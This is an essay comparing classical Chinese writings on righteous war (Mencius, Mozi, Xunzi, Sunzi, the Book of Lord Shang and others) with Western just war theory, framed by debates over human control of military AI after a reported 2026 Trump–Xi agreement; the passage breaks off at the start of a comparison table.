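# Chinese and Western Norms of Restraint in War and the Prospects for Limiting Military AI

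## What it would mean for China and the West to share norms of war

Just war theory is the Western body of thought on when a state may go to war and how it must fight. China has a similarly old literature on the same questions. Its classical term for a morally justified war is *yizhan*, "righteous war" (*zhengyi zhanzheng* in modern Chinese). Writers in both traditions call for a just cause, a rightful authority and restraint in the fighting. Comparing the traditions now has a practical use because the United States and China are both building weapons that use artificial intelligence to find and strike targets, and limits on these weapons would have little effect if they excluded either country.

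On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, and each government then reported a commitment to human control of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Yang and Wang's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called on the two countries to keep AI under human control at all times, but does not mention military use. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Does the nearly identical wording rest on anything the two rivals share?

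### Moral criteria and legal rules

Aristotle held that war needs a just cause, Cicero that only a proper authority may wage it, and Augustine that those who wage it must have the right intention. Thomas Aquinas worked these ideas into a system in the thirteenth century. Theorists now divide the subject into *jus ad bellum*, the conditions for going to war, and *jus in bello*, the rules for conduct in war. Fraser, in *The Mozi and Just War Theory in Pre-Han Thought*, lists the criteria that most theorists accept, six for going to war and four for fighting it. The table pairs each criterion with the nearest rule in present-day international law.

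| Criterion | What it asks | Nearest legal rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Going to war** | | |
| Just cause | A good reason, such as resisting aggression | UN Charter: self-defence against armed attack, or Security Council approval |
| Right intention | The just cause is the real motive | None |
| Proper authority | Those who start the war have the legitimate power to do so | Security Council, for force other than self-defence |
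| Probable success | A good chance of achieving the aim | None |
| Last resort | Peaceful means come first | Duty to settle disputes peacefully; self-defence only where necessary |
| Proportionality of the war | Expected good outweighs harm to everyone affected | Self-defence in proportion to the attack |
| **Fighting it** | | |
| Distinction | No attacks on the innocent, extreme cases aside | No attacks on civilians |
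| Proportionality in attack | No more force than the aim justifies | No attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military gain |
| Captives | Humane treatment | Third Geneva Convention |
| Illicit means | No genocide, rape, or chemical or biological weapons | Separate treaties on each weapon and crime |

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers only the lower part of the table. The UN Charter governs the decision to go to war. Just war theory is a moral argument that anyone may accept or reject, whereas the law is a set of treaties and customs that binds states whether or not they find its reasoning persuasive. The law of armed conflict also applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war, so a soldier in an aggressor's army who spares civilians commits no war crime by fighting. Some moral philosophers think this treats that soldier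 too leniently.

States are not all bound by the same treaties. China joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells out distinction and proportionality. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts both principles as binding.

Fraser reasonably uses the Western list as a baseline for reading Chinese texts. But a reader who starts from the list's ten headings will find Chinese passages to put under them, and may miss concerns that fit none of them.

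### The Chinese schools and strategic culture

Most classical Chinese arguments about war date from the Warring States period (481–221 BCE), when seven large states and many small ones fought each other almost without pause. Confucians judged a war largely by the ruler behind it. A humane king might send an army to punish a tyrant, but his virtue ought to make most fighting unnecessary. Mohists, followers of the fifth-century BCE thinker Mozi, counted the harm to everyone, condemned unprovoked attack and became experts in defending besieged cities. The Daoist classic *Daodejing* calls weapons ill-omened tools that a ruler should use only when he has no choice. Legalists treated farming and war as the two sources of state power and cared little whether a war was righteous. The military writers, of whom Sunzi is the best known, asked how to win with the least loss.

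Governments do not always act on the ideals in these books, so scholars also study strategic culture, meaning lasting beliefs in a society or its elite about the role and usefulness of force. A norm concerns what people ought to do, while strategic culture includes what they assume will work. A leadership can sincerely believe that aggression is wrong and also believe that a short, sharp attack will make a neighbour behave. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether Chinese ideals of restraint have predicted Chinese conduct, and the same is true of American ideals and American wars.

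### Where an autonomous weapon begins

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which has governed American policy since 2012. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the directive classifies weapons by the human's role in targeting, regardless of what the machine is made of.

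A sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a fenced area fits the definition. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, a guided bomb does not, and neither does a loitering munition (a drone that circles before striking) if a person picked its target beforehand.

It is sometimes unclear whether a person or a weapon chose a target. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. An officer chose that formation, so the swarm is only semi-autonomous under the directive. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the directive does not settle whether the officer or the drones chose those targets. It is also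 unclear whether the officer is accountable if the swarm hits the wrong thing.

Part of the trouble is the word "select" in the directive. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, doubts that anyone knows whether it means more than "detect". Other governments have defined autonomous weapons differently. In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard that Air University, the US Air Force's college, read as close to demanding self-awareness. In 2018 China told the CCW, the UN forum in Geneva that discusses these weapons, that they have five basic features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they learn beyond what people expect. That definition excludes the sentry gun, because its commander can switch it off, and almost anything else an army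 would want to buy. A ban on autonomous weapons in the Chinese sense of 2018 would restrict both countries very little.

Human control means that people make, or can stop, decisions to use force. Engineers and lawyers usually classify weapons by the person's role. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts and a person can step in. "Out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets alone. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats the difference between the last two as one of degree. Its examples support this, since the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome may permit human oversight but work faster than a person can usefully follow, and a supervisor with two seconds to object has only nominal control.

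American policy mostly avoids the phrase. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Tan recalls that in 2016 the US mission to the UN said this wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. As Lawfare points out, the directive bans nothing, contrary to common belief. It only determines which systems must pass an extra review before development. Bessent's wording in November was looser still. If the promise covers only "major" military actions, a swarm that picks out one tank on its own may not breach it.

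### Three grades of overlap

"Shared" can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about whether China and the West share norms of war often have different meanings in mind.

The weakest form of shared norms is a shared vocabulary. Two governments could both promise human control of sentry guns, but one might mean that an officer switched the gun on and can switch it off, while the other means that a soldier approves every shot. They could then deploy different guns under the same agreement. Agreement on vocabulary can also be fragile. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House announced in September 2026 that the two leaders would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Two months later, Yang and Wang reported Trump speaking of super intelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence.

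Another way to share norms is to reach the same verdicts for different reasons. Mohists condemned unprovoked conquest because it harms people on both sides, and they argued that an invader does what a thief or a murderer does on a far larger scale. Many modern Western theorists condemn conquest because it violates a people's right to govern itself, which it would do even if nobody died. The American philosopher John Rawls called this sort of agreement an overlapping consensus. People who hold different religious or philosophical doctrines endorse the same principles, each from within their own doctrine, without trying to settle their dispute about foundations. Rawls developed the idea for citizens of a single democracy. He later argued that some non-liberal peoples could accept the same international rules as liberal ones, but applying the term to Beijing and Washington still stretches it,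 and whether they have such a consensus would need to be established.

The two traditions agree most closely on punitive war, where they share an argument as well as a conclusion. Fraser shows that early Chinese texts justify attacking another state by analogy with criminal punishment, with war as a possible penalty for a ruler who commits the crime of brutalising his people. Aquinas, drawing on Augustine, likewise required that the enemy deserve attack because of some wrong. But this argument justifies starting wars, and the UN Charter does not accept it, so closer agreement between the traditions does not always mean agreement on restraint.

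### Telling a norm from a phrase

Rhetorical convergence occurs when two sides use the same words, but the words do not affect what either side does when restraint would put it at a disadvantage. Three questions help distinguish it from a norm with some force: whether the norm changes a choice in such cases, whether it binds the speaker as well as the rival, and whether officials invoke it at home as well as abroad.

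An old story shows why it matters what a state gives up when it holds back from war. The king of Chu was preparing to attack the small state of Song, and Mozi travelled to his court to dissuade him, comparing him to a rich man who steals a neighbour's broken cart. The king granted the point but said he would attack anyway, since his engineer had already built the siege engines. He gave up only when Mozi demonstrated, using a belt and some sticks as models, that Song's defenders could defeat every one of those engines. The king had accepted the norm in conversation, but he changed his decision because he expected to fail. A modern state may likewise hold back because it is frightened or short of money, and its restraint is then little evidence of its norms.

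Requiring human control of weapons has a clear military disadvantage. Most drones today need a constant link to an operator, and according to CSIS, a drone drifts off or crashes when jamming cuts that link. An army that insists on a human decision for every strike accepts that it will lose some drones this way, and perhaps some battles. If either government had rejected a weapon that works without the link on the grounds that no person would choose its targets, that would be strong evidence of a norm.

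Propaganda does worse than policy on the question of whether speakers hold themselves to the norms they invoke. In October 2026 a programme from the Chinese state broadcaster, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), included a segment on military AI. It retold an American report that an AI-assisted intelligence analysis had mistaken a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and that US forces had begun preparing to board it before an officer caught the error. It then covered the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" force. The segment mentions no Chinese system. American officials do something similar. In the interview in which Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and an American lead the best defence against them. Neither example proves bad faith, as governments everywhere find it easier to talk about a rival's mistakes. But a government that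 raises a norm only about the other side's weapons is using it to complain about a rival.

A norm is in use at home when officials press it on their own colleagues through orders, training and purchasing rules. Directive 3000.09 counts in America's favour, although it requires a review and does not impose a prohibition. Xinhua published Xi's sentence about human control in Chinese for Chinese readers, which is some evidence of use at home, but a news report places no constraint on weapons buyers. The Chinese army publishes much less about its internal rules than the Pentagon does, so a lack of public evidence is weaker evidence about China than it would be about the United States.

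### Whether the reasons matter

A treaty governs conduct, so its parties do not need to share the same reasons for signing it. An inspector can count missiles without asking why a government agreed to the number. Chinese and Western negotiators have left reasons out of an agreement before. When the UN drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the Chinese delegate, Peng Chun Chang, argued for keeping God and nature out of the text so that people of different beliefs could accept it, and the declaration passed without either. Governments gave up little by voting for it, because it was a statement of principle and not a treaty, but it shows that leaving out the reasons can be a deliberate way to reach agreement as well as a way to avoid hard questions.

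The reasons behind a shared rule matter because they affect whether it lasts. Two countries could agree that a person must approve every strike, one because machines still confuse civilians with soldiers and the other because it believes a machine should not decide whether a human being dies, however accurate it is. While machines make many mistakes, both positions lead to the same policy. Once machines improve, the first country would have a reason to drop the rule, perhaps even a humanitarian one, and the second would see this as a betrayal. AI is improving quickly enough for this to happen within the life of an ordinary treaty.

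New technology can also make a treaty's wording outdated. CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving out of the drone and into the software that gathers sensor data, assigns targets and directs many drones at once, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover that software. A treaty written about munitions might not. The parties would then have to decide whether the rule applies to the software, and the obvious way to decide is to ask what the rule was for.

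Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus, which each party supports on moral grounds, from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts only as long as the balance of power behind it. A government that accepts limits only because it is behind in the technology has reason to reconsider them once it catches up. Such an agreement may still be good enough, since many useful agreements rest on interest alone, and even a temporary one prevents trouble while it lasts.

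Drafters can also plan for change by requiring regular reviews. The United States has begun to do this with its own rules. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. A treaty could do the same, but each review would reopen the question of what the limit is meant to protect. If the two governments had never agreed on the answer, they would be negotiating it when their weapons were more advanced.

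## What classical Chinese texts say about war

Some classical Chinese writers told rulers that attacking a neighbour is wrong, others that the attacker loses more than he gains, and several argued both in the same chapter. A ruler who holds back only because a siege would bring heavy losses loses that reason once someone invents a way to take a city with fewer losses.

Nearly all the texts date from the fourth and third centuries BCE. In the annotated translation *Mencius*, Eno (2016) describes how mass conscript armies with iron weapons had by then replaced small forces of aristocrats in chariots, and how killing reached a scale unmatched until modern times. The writers were mostly teachers and travelling advisers who hoped some ruler would employ them. Their books are good evidence of the arguments a ruler of the time could hear, but not of how rulers acted. Followers compiled most of the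 books over decades, inventing speeches and adjusting history to suit their doctrine, so the Mencius or Mozi who speaks in them is partly a literary character.

### Mencius and the invasion of Yan

Lo's *The Right of Self-Defense in Confucianism* traces the earliest recorded use of *yizhan* (righteous war) to the *Mencius*. In 7B2 Mencius remarks that the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a court chronicle of the years 722 to 481 BCE, contains no righteous wars, though some were better than others. He says this because only a superior can correct a subordinate by force. His word for a legitimate campaign, *zheng*, is close to a word for setting things straight. By Mencius's day the Zhou king, in theory the superior of every other ruler, controlled little more than the land around his capital, so nobody had the standing to order a campaign.

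Mencius also thought a good ruler could earn that standing. In 1B11 he describes how Tang, who founded the Shang dynasty from a tiny state, marched against one misruled territory after another while people elsewhere complained that he was leaving them until last. They looked for him as people look for storm clouds in a drought. Markets stayed open and farmers kept ploughing, because Tang executed rulers and comforted their subjects. Mencius rejected a revered old document that described shields floating on blood during King Wu's overthrow of the Shang (7B3), reasoning that so humane a man could not have needed to shed so much. Because he judged the historical record by his theory, he is an unreliable source on how ancient campaigns were fought.

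Lo finds four just causes in the *Mencius*. A ruler may defend his own state, and a virtuous leader may overthrow a tyrant at home. A lord may punish a tyrant elsewhere on behalf of the royal court, and the virtuous ruler of an independent state may do so on his own account. Lo treats all four as self-defence, because a tyrant commits aggression against his own subjects and a rescuer helps them defend themselves. The rescuer should come at the subjects' request. Ordinary people may join a revolt but not begin one. The fourth cause fits badly with 7B2 because it allows one peer to punish another, and Lo relies on the rescuer's virtue to justify the exception. Fraser gives authority more weight and suggests that Mencius may have required a mandate from Heaven.

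Mencius had to apply these ideas to a war in 314 BCE, while he held a high advisory post in the state of Qi. In Yan, Qi's northern neighbour, the ruler Zikuai had handed his throne to a minister, Zizhi, and Zikuai's son had started a civil war to get it back. A Qi courtier asked Mencius in private whether Yan deserved to be attacked. Mencius said yes, because Zikuai had no authority to give the state away and Zizhi had none to accept it (2B8). His objection was to the succession, and he mentions that Yan's rulers were cruel to their people only after the war, in 1B11.

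Qi attacked Yan and won within fifty days. King Xuan of Qi thought that human power alone could not have won so quickly, and that Heaven might punish him if he did not annex Yan (1B10). Mencius told him to annex it if that would please its people, as King Wu had done with the Shang, and otherwise to refrain, as Wu's father, King Wen, had. He said the people had brought food and drink to Qi's soldiers because they were fleeing flood and fire, and that they would turn away if Qi made the water deeper and the fire hotter.

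King Xuan of Qi annexed Yan. His men killed elders, put young people in fetters, destroyed ancestral temples and carried off the sacred vessels. When other states began planning to attack Qi, the king asked Mencius what to do. Mencius advised him to free the captives, stop removing the vessels, choose a new ruler in consultation with the people of Yan, and withdraw (*Mencius* 1B11). He objected to the conduct both because it was wrong and because it had provoked the other states to take up arms against Qi.

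The people of Yan then revolted, and the king admitted he was embarrassed to face Mencius. A courtier tried to excuse the king by reminding Mencius that even the Duke of Zhou, a sage, had once misjudged a man he appointed. Mencius replied that the great men of old corrected their mistakes, while rulers now persist in theirs and make excuses for them (2B9), and he resigned his post.

When asked whether he had urged Qi to attack Yan, Mencius denied it. He said a courtier had asked him only whether Yan deserved attack. If asked who should do the attacking, he would have named an agent of Heaven, just as a murderer may deserve execution but only the chief judge may carry it out. Instead, he said, the war was "one Yan attacking another Yan" (2B8). This is a thin defence, because a famous adviser who gets such a question from a courtier of Yan's strong neighbour can guess how his answer will be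 used. Eno notes that the compilers seem anxious to clear Mencius, and that in another early text, the *Intrigues of the Warring States*, he tells the king not to miss an opportunity like those of Wen and Wu. Eno suspects that the king wanted a well-known Confucian's blessing and manoeuvred him into seeming to give it.

The affair also shows a problem with treating the people's welcome as a sign of legitimacy. A ruler can observe the welcome only after he has invaded, and he is the one who interprets it. Fraser adds that Mencius and the writers who took up his idea never imagine subjects resisting an invader out of attachment to their own state or resentment of foreigners. Yan's revolt looks like such resistance, although Mencius blamed it on Qi's brutality. According to Eno, Yan later rebuilt its army and in 285 joined a coalition that invaded Qi, which never fully recovered. The people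 who compiled the *Mencius* probably knew this, so the warning in 1B11 may partly reflect hindsight.

### Xunzi's king and his army

Xunzi, the other major Confucian of the Warring States, worked in the third century BCE. Chapter 15 of the *Xunzi* is mostly a debate at the court of Zhao about war. A general, the Lord of Linwu, says that armies win through timing, terrain and surprise. Xunzi answers that they win when the people are of one mind with their ruler, and that tricks do not work against such an army.

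In his chapter on warfare, Xunzi says that a true king carries out punishment (*zhu*) and does not make war (*zhan*). The king punishes those who have thrown the common people into disorder. He does not attack a well-defended city or troops who resist. His soldiers do not massacre a town's inhabitants, kill the old or weak, destroy crops, or seize people who submit or flee. They do not move in secret or stay long in the field. But any of the common people who shield a wrongdoer become wrongdoers too, a condition that admirers of the chapter sometimes leave out. In a war where most families have a son in the army, this could include many people.

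One of Xunzi's students asks him why a man who teaches benevolence wants an army, if benevolence means loving others. Xunzi replies that someone who loves people hates to see others harm them, and takes up arms to stop the harm, not to fight over spoils. Another student, Li Si, points out that Qin has won its wars for four generations without benevolence, by taking whatever advantage the situation offered. Xunzi answers that Qin lives in constant fear that the other states will unite and crush it. Li Si was not convinced, or not for long, and went to work for Qin, where he rose to be chancellor. He could have cited Qin's conquest of all its rivals by 221 BCE as support for his view, and Xunzi could have cited the dynasty's collapse about fifteen years later.

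Xunzi gives his first student a moral answer and Li Si a prudential one, but neither answer tells a ruler which states he may invade. Fraser points out that Xunzi comes closest to a criterion when he says that a king sends congratulations, not an army, to a state whose ruler and subjects delight in each other. Fraser worries that this could license a strong ruler to seize any state whose leaders he thinks less virtuous than himself. Daily Philosophy's *Confucianism and Just War* describes the punitive expedition as a police action, which suits Xunzi's distinction between punishing and fighting. Unlike police officers, however, Xunzi's king answers to no court and is restrained only by his own virtue.

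### The Mohist case against attack

The Mohists drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same analogy between war and punishment. Their main statement is in chapters 17 to 19 of the *Mozi*, titled "Condemning Aggression", which appear in W. P. Mei's translation in the Chinese Text Project's *Book 5*.

Chapter 17 of the *Mozi* argues against offensive war on purely moral grounds. A man who steals peaches does wrong because he harms someone else to benefit himself. Stealing pigs is worse, stealing horses and oxen is worse than that, and killing a man for his clothes and sword is worse still. If one murder deserves one death sentence, ten murders deserve ten and a hundred murders a hundred. Yet when a ruler attacks a whole state, gentlemen call him righteous and record it for posterity. The chapter compares them to a man who calls a little black "black" but a lot of black "white."

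Chapter 18 of the *Mozi* argues that wars of conquest harm the states that wage them. Spring campaigns interrupt the sowing and autumn campaigns the harvest. Arrows, tents and shields rot or never come back. Thousands die to take a small walled city, although the large states already have more towns and land than people to fill them. A defender of conquest objects that four states have grown enormously through war. Mozi compares them to the four or five patients in ten thousand who benefit from a drug that no loyal son would give his parents. The objector says that the losers were incompetent and that he is not. Mozi replies with the example of King He Lü of Wu, who drilled his soldiers for seven years and beat his strongest neighbour. Wu was later wiped out by a state it had humbled.

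The drug argument works if the question is which rule everyone should follow, and Fraser explains that the Mohists meant such a rule by the Way. It does less to discourage a king who is sure he will be one of the five who benefit.

The Mohists held that the right action is whatever benefits "all under heaven", so calculating a war's losses is a moral argument as well as a practical one, provided that the calculation includes the enemy's dead. Fraser therefore reads the Mohists as consequentialists, meaning that they judged actions by their results for everyone affected, though other scholars dispute the label.

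Chapter 19 of the *Mozi* responds to critics who pointed out that three of the ancient sage-kings the Mohists revered had launched invasions. Mozi answers that the critics have confused his terms, because the sage-kings were carrying out punishment (*zhu*), not attack (*gong*), and Heaven had openly ordered it. According to the chapter, it rained blood for three days and ice came in summer before Yu marched on the Miao tribes. Before the Shang fell, a red bird landed with a jade sceptre in its beak and announced that Heaven had chosen King Wen. Brooks traces how this chapter echoes the two before it, and on the dating that Fraser accepts, it is the latest of the three, from the last decades of the fourth century BCE. The exception for punishment therefore looks like an answer to critics, and the Mohists may have begun by opposing all offensive war.

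Fraser reads the stories of portents as a serious theory. Since rulers of equal rank cannot punish each other, only Heaven can authorise a punitive war. It does so through miracles that everybody can see, so a ruler cannot claim to have received its approval privately. Because no such miracles occur, no war can meet this test. Fraser thinks this may have been a shrewd way to stop rulers from justifying conquest as punishment.

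In chapter 49 of the *Mozi*, Lord Wen of Lu Yang wants to attack the state of Zheng, whose people have murdered their rulers for three generations. He says he would only be helping Heaven, which has already sent Zheng three years of famine. Mozi asks him to imagine a father who beats his useless son, and a neighbour who then beats the son with a bigger stick and says he is carrying out the father's wishes. Signs that Heaven is angry with a state therefore don't justify attacking it, because they also show that Heaven has already punished it.

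In Fraser's reading, the Mohists accept only defensive war, including the defence of innocent neighbours, and not every defensive war. When the Lord of Lu fears an attack by Qi, Mozi advises him to govern well, make friends of the surrounding states, speak humbly and serve Qi. However, chapters 18 and 49 both tell of alliances that destroyed a serial conqueror, and the Mohists do not condemn the allies. Fraser takes this as a hint that several states acting together might have an authority that one state lacks.

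Modern retellings tend to loosen these limits. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, presented Mozi as believing that a neighbouring state might be justified in using force against a government that made its people suffer. Lord Wen could have made his case on those grounds, but Mozi rejects it in chapter 49.

### Gongshu Ban's ladder

Chapter 50 of the *Mozi* tells how Mozi travels to Chu to save the state of Song. He first tries a moral argument on Gongshu Ban, the engineer who has built a new ladder for scaling city walls. Mozi offers him gold to kill a man who has insulted Mozi, and Gongshu Ban is offended, because his principles forbid murder. Mozi replies that Song has done nothing wrong, and that a man who refuses to kill one person but will help to kill many does not understand what kind of thing he is doing. Gongshu Ban admits the point but says he cannot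 stop, because he has already promised the ladder to the king of Chu. Mozi's journey ends when the king sees that his siege engines would fail.

After Gongshu Ban has tried all nine of his methods against Mozi's model defences, he says he knows another way to win but will not reveal it. Mozi tells the king that Gongshu Ban means to kill Mozi, but that this would not help, because three hundred of Mozi's followers are already on the walls of Song with his equipment. The king gives up the attack. On the way home Mozi passes through Song in the rain, and the gatekeeper will not let him in to shelter.

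The story of Gongshu Ban's ladders is a rare ancient account of a state that had a new weapon and did not use it. But the king does not destroy the ladders or promise to build no more, and Gongshu Ban goes on working. Both men concede the moral argument, but it does not change their plans. The Mohists responded to a better means of attack with a better defence, which they supplied to small states that needed it.

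The Mohists did not object to weapons as such. Their siege manuals, which survive as later chapters of the *Mozi*, describe furnaces and bellows for pumping smoke into enemy tunnels. In chapter 49, Gongshu Ban is very pleased with a wooden bird he has carved that stays in the air for three days. Mozi tells him that a carpenter who makes a good linchpin for a cart has done better, because work is skilful when it benefits people. By that test, a ladder is bad work when it is used to conquer Song and presumably acceptable when it is used to rescue somebody.

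The story shows what the Mohists believed would stop a king, but it cannot establish that a king of Chu ever called off such an invasion. Fraser treats it as a single literary narrative, alongside a group of Mohist dialogues that are hard to date and probably include invented ones. 5000yan's *墨守成规 (Stick to the Rules)* traces an idiom about "Mozi's defence" to the story. Chinese speakers now use the idiom, without thinking of sieges, to describe someone who clings to old ways.

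### Soldiers and a Daoist

Sunzi's *Art of War* is a manual for generals, and almost all its arguments for restraint concern the money, labor, time and lives that war consumes. An army of a hundred thousand costs a thousand pieces of gold a day (chapter 2) and keeps seven hundred thousand households from their farm work (chapter 13). Sunzi says that no state has ever profited from a long war. The best general makes the enemy submit without a battle, by spoiling his plans or breaking up his alliances, and attacks cities only when he must (chapter 3). Shields and siege engines take three months to build, and earthworks take three more. A commander who loses patience sends his men up the walls like ants, and a third of them die without taking the city.

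Mozi would have agreed with all of Sunzi's figures, but Sunzi counts only his own side's losses. He recommends living off the enemy's grain, because one measure of it saves twenty from home, and treating prisoners well, because they make the army stronger. The first of his five ways to attack with fire is to burn the enemy's men. No passage in the thirteen chapters of the *Art of War* forbids killing civilians, and a quick, cheap conquest would satisfy all of Sunzi's advice. He comes closest to a moral warning at the end of chapter 12, where he tells rulers never to start a war in anger, because anger passes but the dead do not come back to life. Even there, he goes on to say that this caution keeps the state safe and the army whole.

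The *Sima fa*, a military text from the state of Qi that scholars usually place in the fourth century BCE, starts from benevolence in its first chapter. It allows killing that brings peace to people and war that puts an end to war. An army sent to punish a guilty ruler may not cut down forests, burn buildings, or take livestock, grain or tools. Soldiers must not hurt the old or the young, or treat grown men as enemies unless they fight, and they should give wounded opponents medical care and send them home. Armies must not campaign in winter or summer, to spare the people on both sides, or attack a state that is in mourning or short of food.

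The *Sima Fa* gives two reasons for one of its rules. Chapter 1 says that the ancients chased a fleeing enemy for no more than a hundred paces, to show respect for ritual. Chapter 2 says that they did not chase far because an army that holds back is hard to lure into a trap. A commander who saw no value in ritual could still follow the rule for the second reason, but that reason would not restrain him once he was sure there was no trap.

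The author places all these customs in a better past, so he knew that the armies of his own time did not follow them. The *Zuo zhuan*, a chronicle, records an argument over such customs. In 638 BCE the duke of Song refused to attack a Chu army while it was crossing a river, and refused again before it had formed its ranks. He lost the battle and took a wound that killed him the next year. He explained that a gentleman does not strike a wounded man twice or capture anyone with grey hair. His minister Ziyu objected that if the duke felt so sorry for the wounded, he should not have wounded them in the first place, and if he pitied the grey-haired, he should have surrendered.

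The *Laozi*, or *Daodejing*, gives little advice on conduct in battle and focuses on the victor's state of mind. Most of chapter 31 survives on bamboo strips from a tomb of about 300 BCE. The chapter calls weapons ill-omened tools and explains that the place of honour is on the left on happy occasions and on the right at funerals. In an army the lieutenant stands on the left and the commander on the right, because war follows the rites of mourning. According to the chapter, a man who finds victory beautiful enjoys killing people, and someone who enjoys killing will never get his way in the world. It says the victor should weep for the dead and hold a funeral.

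The remark about getting one's way gives a prudential reason for restraint, and chapter 30 gives others: thorns grow where armies have camped, and bad harvests follow. A ruler can satisfy Sunzi's advice by winning with small losses, but he would still have a duty to mourn. The weak point is the phrase that allows war when there is no choice, because the author does not explain when a ruler has no choice, and most rulers who start wars say they had none.

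### Righteous arms in the service of Qin

In 239 BCE, scholars working for Lü Buwei, chief minister of Qin, finished the *Lüshi chunqiu*, an encyclopedia intended for Qin's young king. Several essays in its seventh book defend *yi bing*, "righteous arms", against two sets of opponents.

Some thinkers had called on states to lay down their arms. Two of them, Song Xing and Yin Wen, seem to have believed that people's real needs are few and that anyone who understood this would have no reason to fight, but their detailed arguments are lost. Lü's scholars reply that fighting is as old as mankind, and that the world needs punitive war just as a family needs the whip and a state needs punishments. They argue that the harm war does is no reason to abolish it, just as people don't ban food because someone has died of eating it, or boats because someone has drowned.

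The other opponents, probably Mohists, approved of defence and condemned attack. The essays answer that attack and defence are a single activity with no fixed line between them. They argue that anyone who always sides with the defender will end up protecting tyrants and killing innocent soldiers to do it, and that only the righteousness of the cause matters. Fraser thinks this argument fails against the Mohists, because they defended only innocent states and could distinguish attack from defence by the purpose of the fighting.

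The essays then describe how a righteous army behaves. It spares the people, the crops, the graves and the livestock. Heralds go ahead to announce that the army has come only for the ruler. The conquerors honour the old, help widows and orphans, and share out the state's wealth. Those who aid the ruler die. These rules have few moral or practical faults except for the last one, which is as vague as Xunzi's condition about people who shield the wrongdoer.

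The theory of righteous arms counts heavy taxes, arrogance and departing from the old institutions, as well as killing innocent people, among the crimes that justify invasion. Fraser judges this far too low a bar. It suited Qin, which conquered all its rivals within twenty years and used the theory in its official propaganda. Any victor could claim that winning proved he had Heaven's mandate, and so had been entitled to punish the others all along.

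The same book contains an anecdote that its sponsors might have applied to themselves. The philosopher Gongsun Long urged King Zhao of Yan, whose armies had taken their revenge on Qi, to lay down his arms. The king said he liked the idea very much and would discuss it with his advisers. Gongsun Long replied that the king had supported every expert who shared his wish to destroy Qi, and that the men at his court were still all specialists in war. He told the king that he would not disarm, and the king had no answer.

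### The Book of Lord Shang

The *Book of Lord Shang* is attributed to Shang Yang, the minister who reformed Qin in the fourth century BCE, though parts of it are later. It holds that a state rises through farming and war (chapter 3) and that all other pursuits are distractions, and it does not consider whether some wars are righteous. A strong state that does not fight builds up poison inside itself, in the form of ritual and music, while one that goes to war discharges the poison on the enemy (chapter 4). Chapter 13 lists the "lice" that eat a state away, including filial piety, benevolence, condemning war and being ashamed to fight. The Mohists and Confucians must have had an audience, or there would have been no need to warn a ruler against them.

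Like Laozi, the Book of Lord Shang says that people hate war, and it concludes that whoever can make them love it will rule the world. It says people should look at war as a hungry wolf looks at meat (chapter 18), and it uses reward and terror to bring this about. Under chapter 19, which dates from around the middle of the third century BCE, a soldier who takes the head of an armoured enemy gets a step in rank, a plot of land and a servant. Men in a storming party who lose their nerve have their faces tattooed or their noses cut off beneath the city wall, while the army watches.

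Such rules met a practical need. *War and Peace*, a chapter on the period's armies, describes how states that had come to depend on mass infantry got ordinary people to fight by compelling them and by cultivating a national identity. Mencius, Xunzi and Lü's scholars all expected a bad ruler's subjects to welcome an invader, but they did not account for the loyalty that states were trying to build at the time.

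The *Book of Lord Shang* advises little restraint in war, and only for tactical reasons. An army should pursue a defeated enemy for no more than ten *li* (about four kilometres) after a big victory and no more than five after a small one (chapter 10). The book also justifies war in terms that sound surprisingly high-minded. If war can do away with war, then even war is permissible, and if killing can do away with killing, then so is killing (chapter 18). The clause about war is almost word for word a sentence in the *Sima fa* about stopping war by means of war. But the *Sima fa* goes on to give rules for protecting the old and the young, while the next clause in the *Book of Lord Shang* applies the same logic to harsh punishments.

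## Where the two traditions agree and where they part

Shang Yang's views have counterparts in the West. The Greek historian Thucydides has Athenian envoys tell the people of Melos, a small island Athens is about to besiege, that justice counts only between equals in power. Political scientists call modern thinkers in this line realists. Realists hold that states look after their own security and that moral talk about war mostly disguises their interests. They work in both Washington and Beijing, but a comparison of moral traditions leaves them out because it covers only the people in each place who thought war needed moral limits. Those people also disagreed among themselves.

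Frettingham and Hwang (2018), in *The Tianxia System and the Search for a Common Ground*, object to how scholars usually compare Chinese and Western thought. Some writers play down what is distinctive in Chinese thought. Others take the differences seriously and then look for common ground, because they fear that cultures without any will fight. Frettingham and Hwang think this search undermines itself. If a moral idea gets its meaning from the tradition around it, a Chinese rule and a Western rule that look alike may turn out to be different rules once someone takes them out of their traditions to compare them. This is a fair objection to comparing the reasons each tradition gives for its rules, but it matters less when comparing their verdicts on what is allowed.

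The table gives each criterion the highest grade of overlap that the evidence supports: the same words, the same verdicts or the same reasons.

| Criterion | Classical Chinese writers | Western just war thinkers | Overlap |
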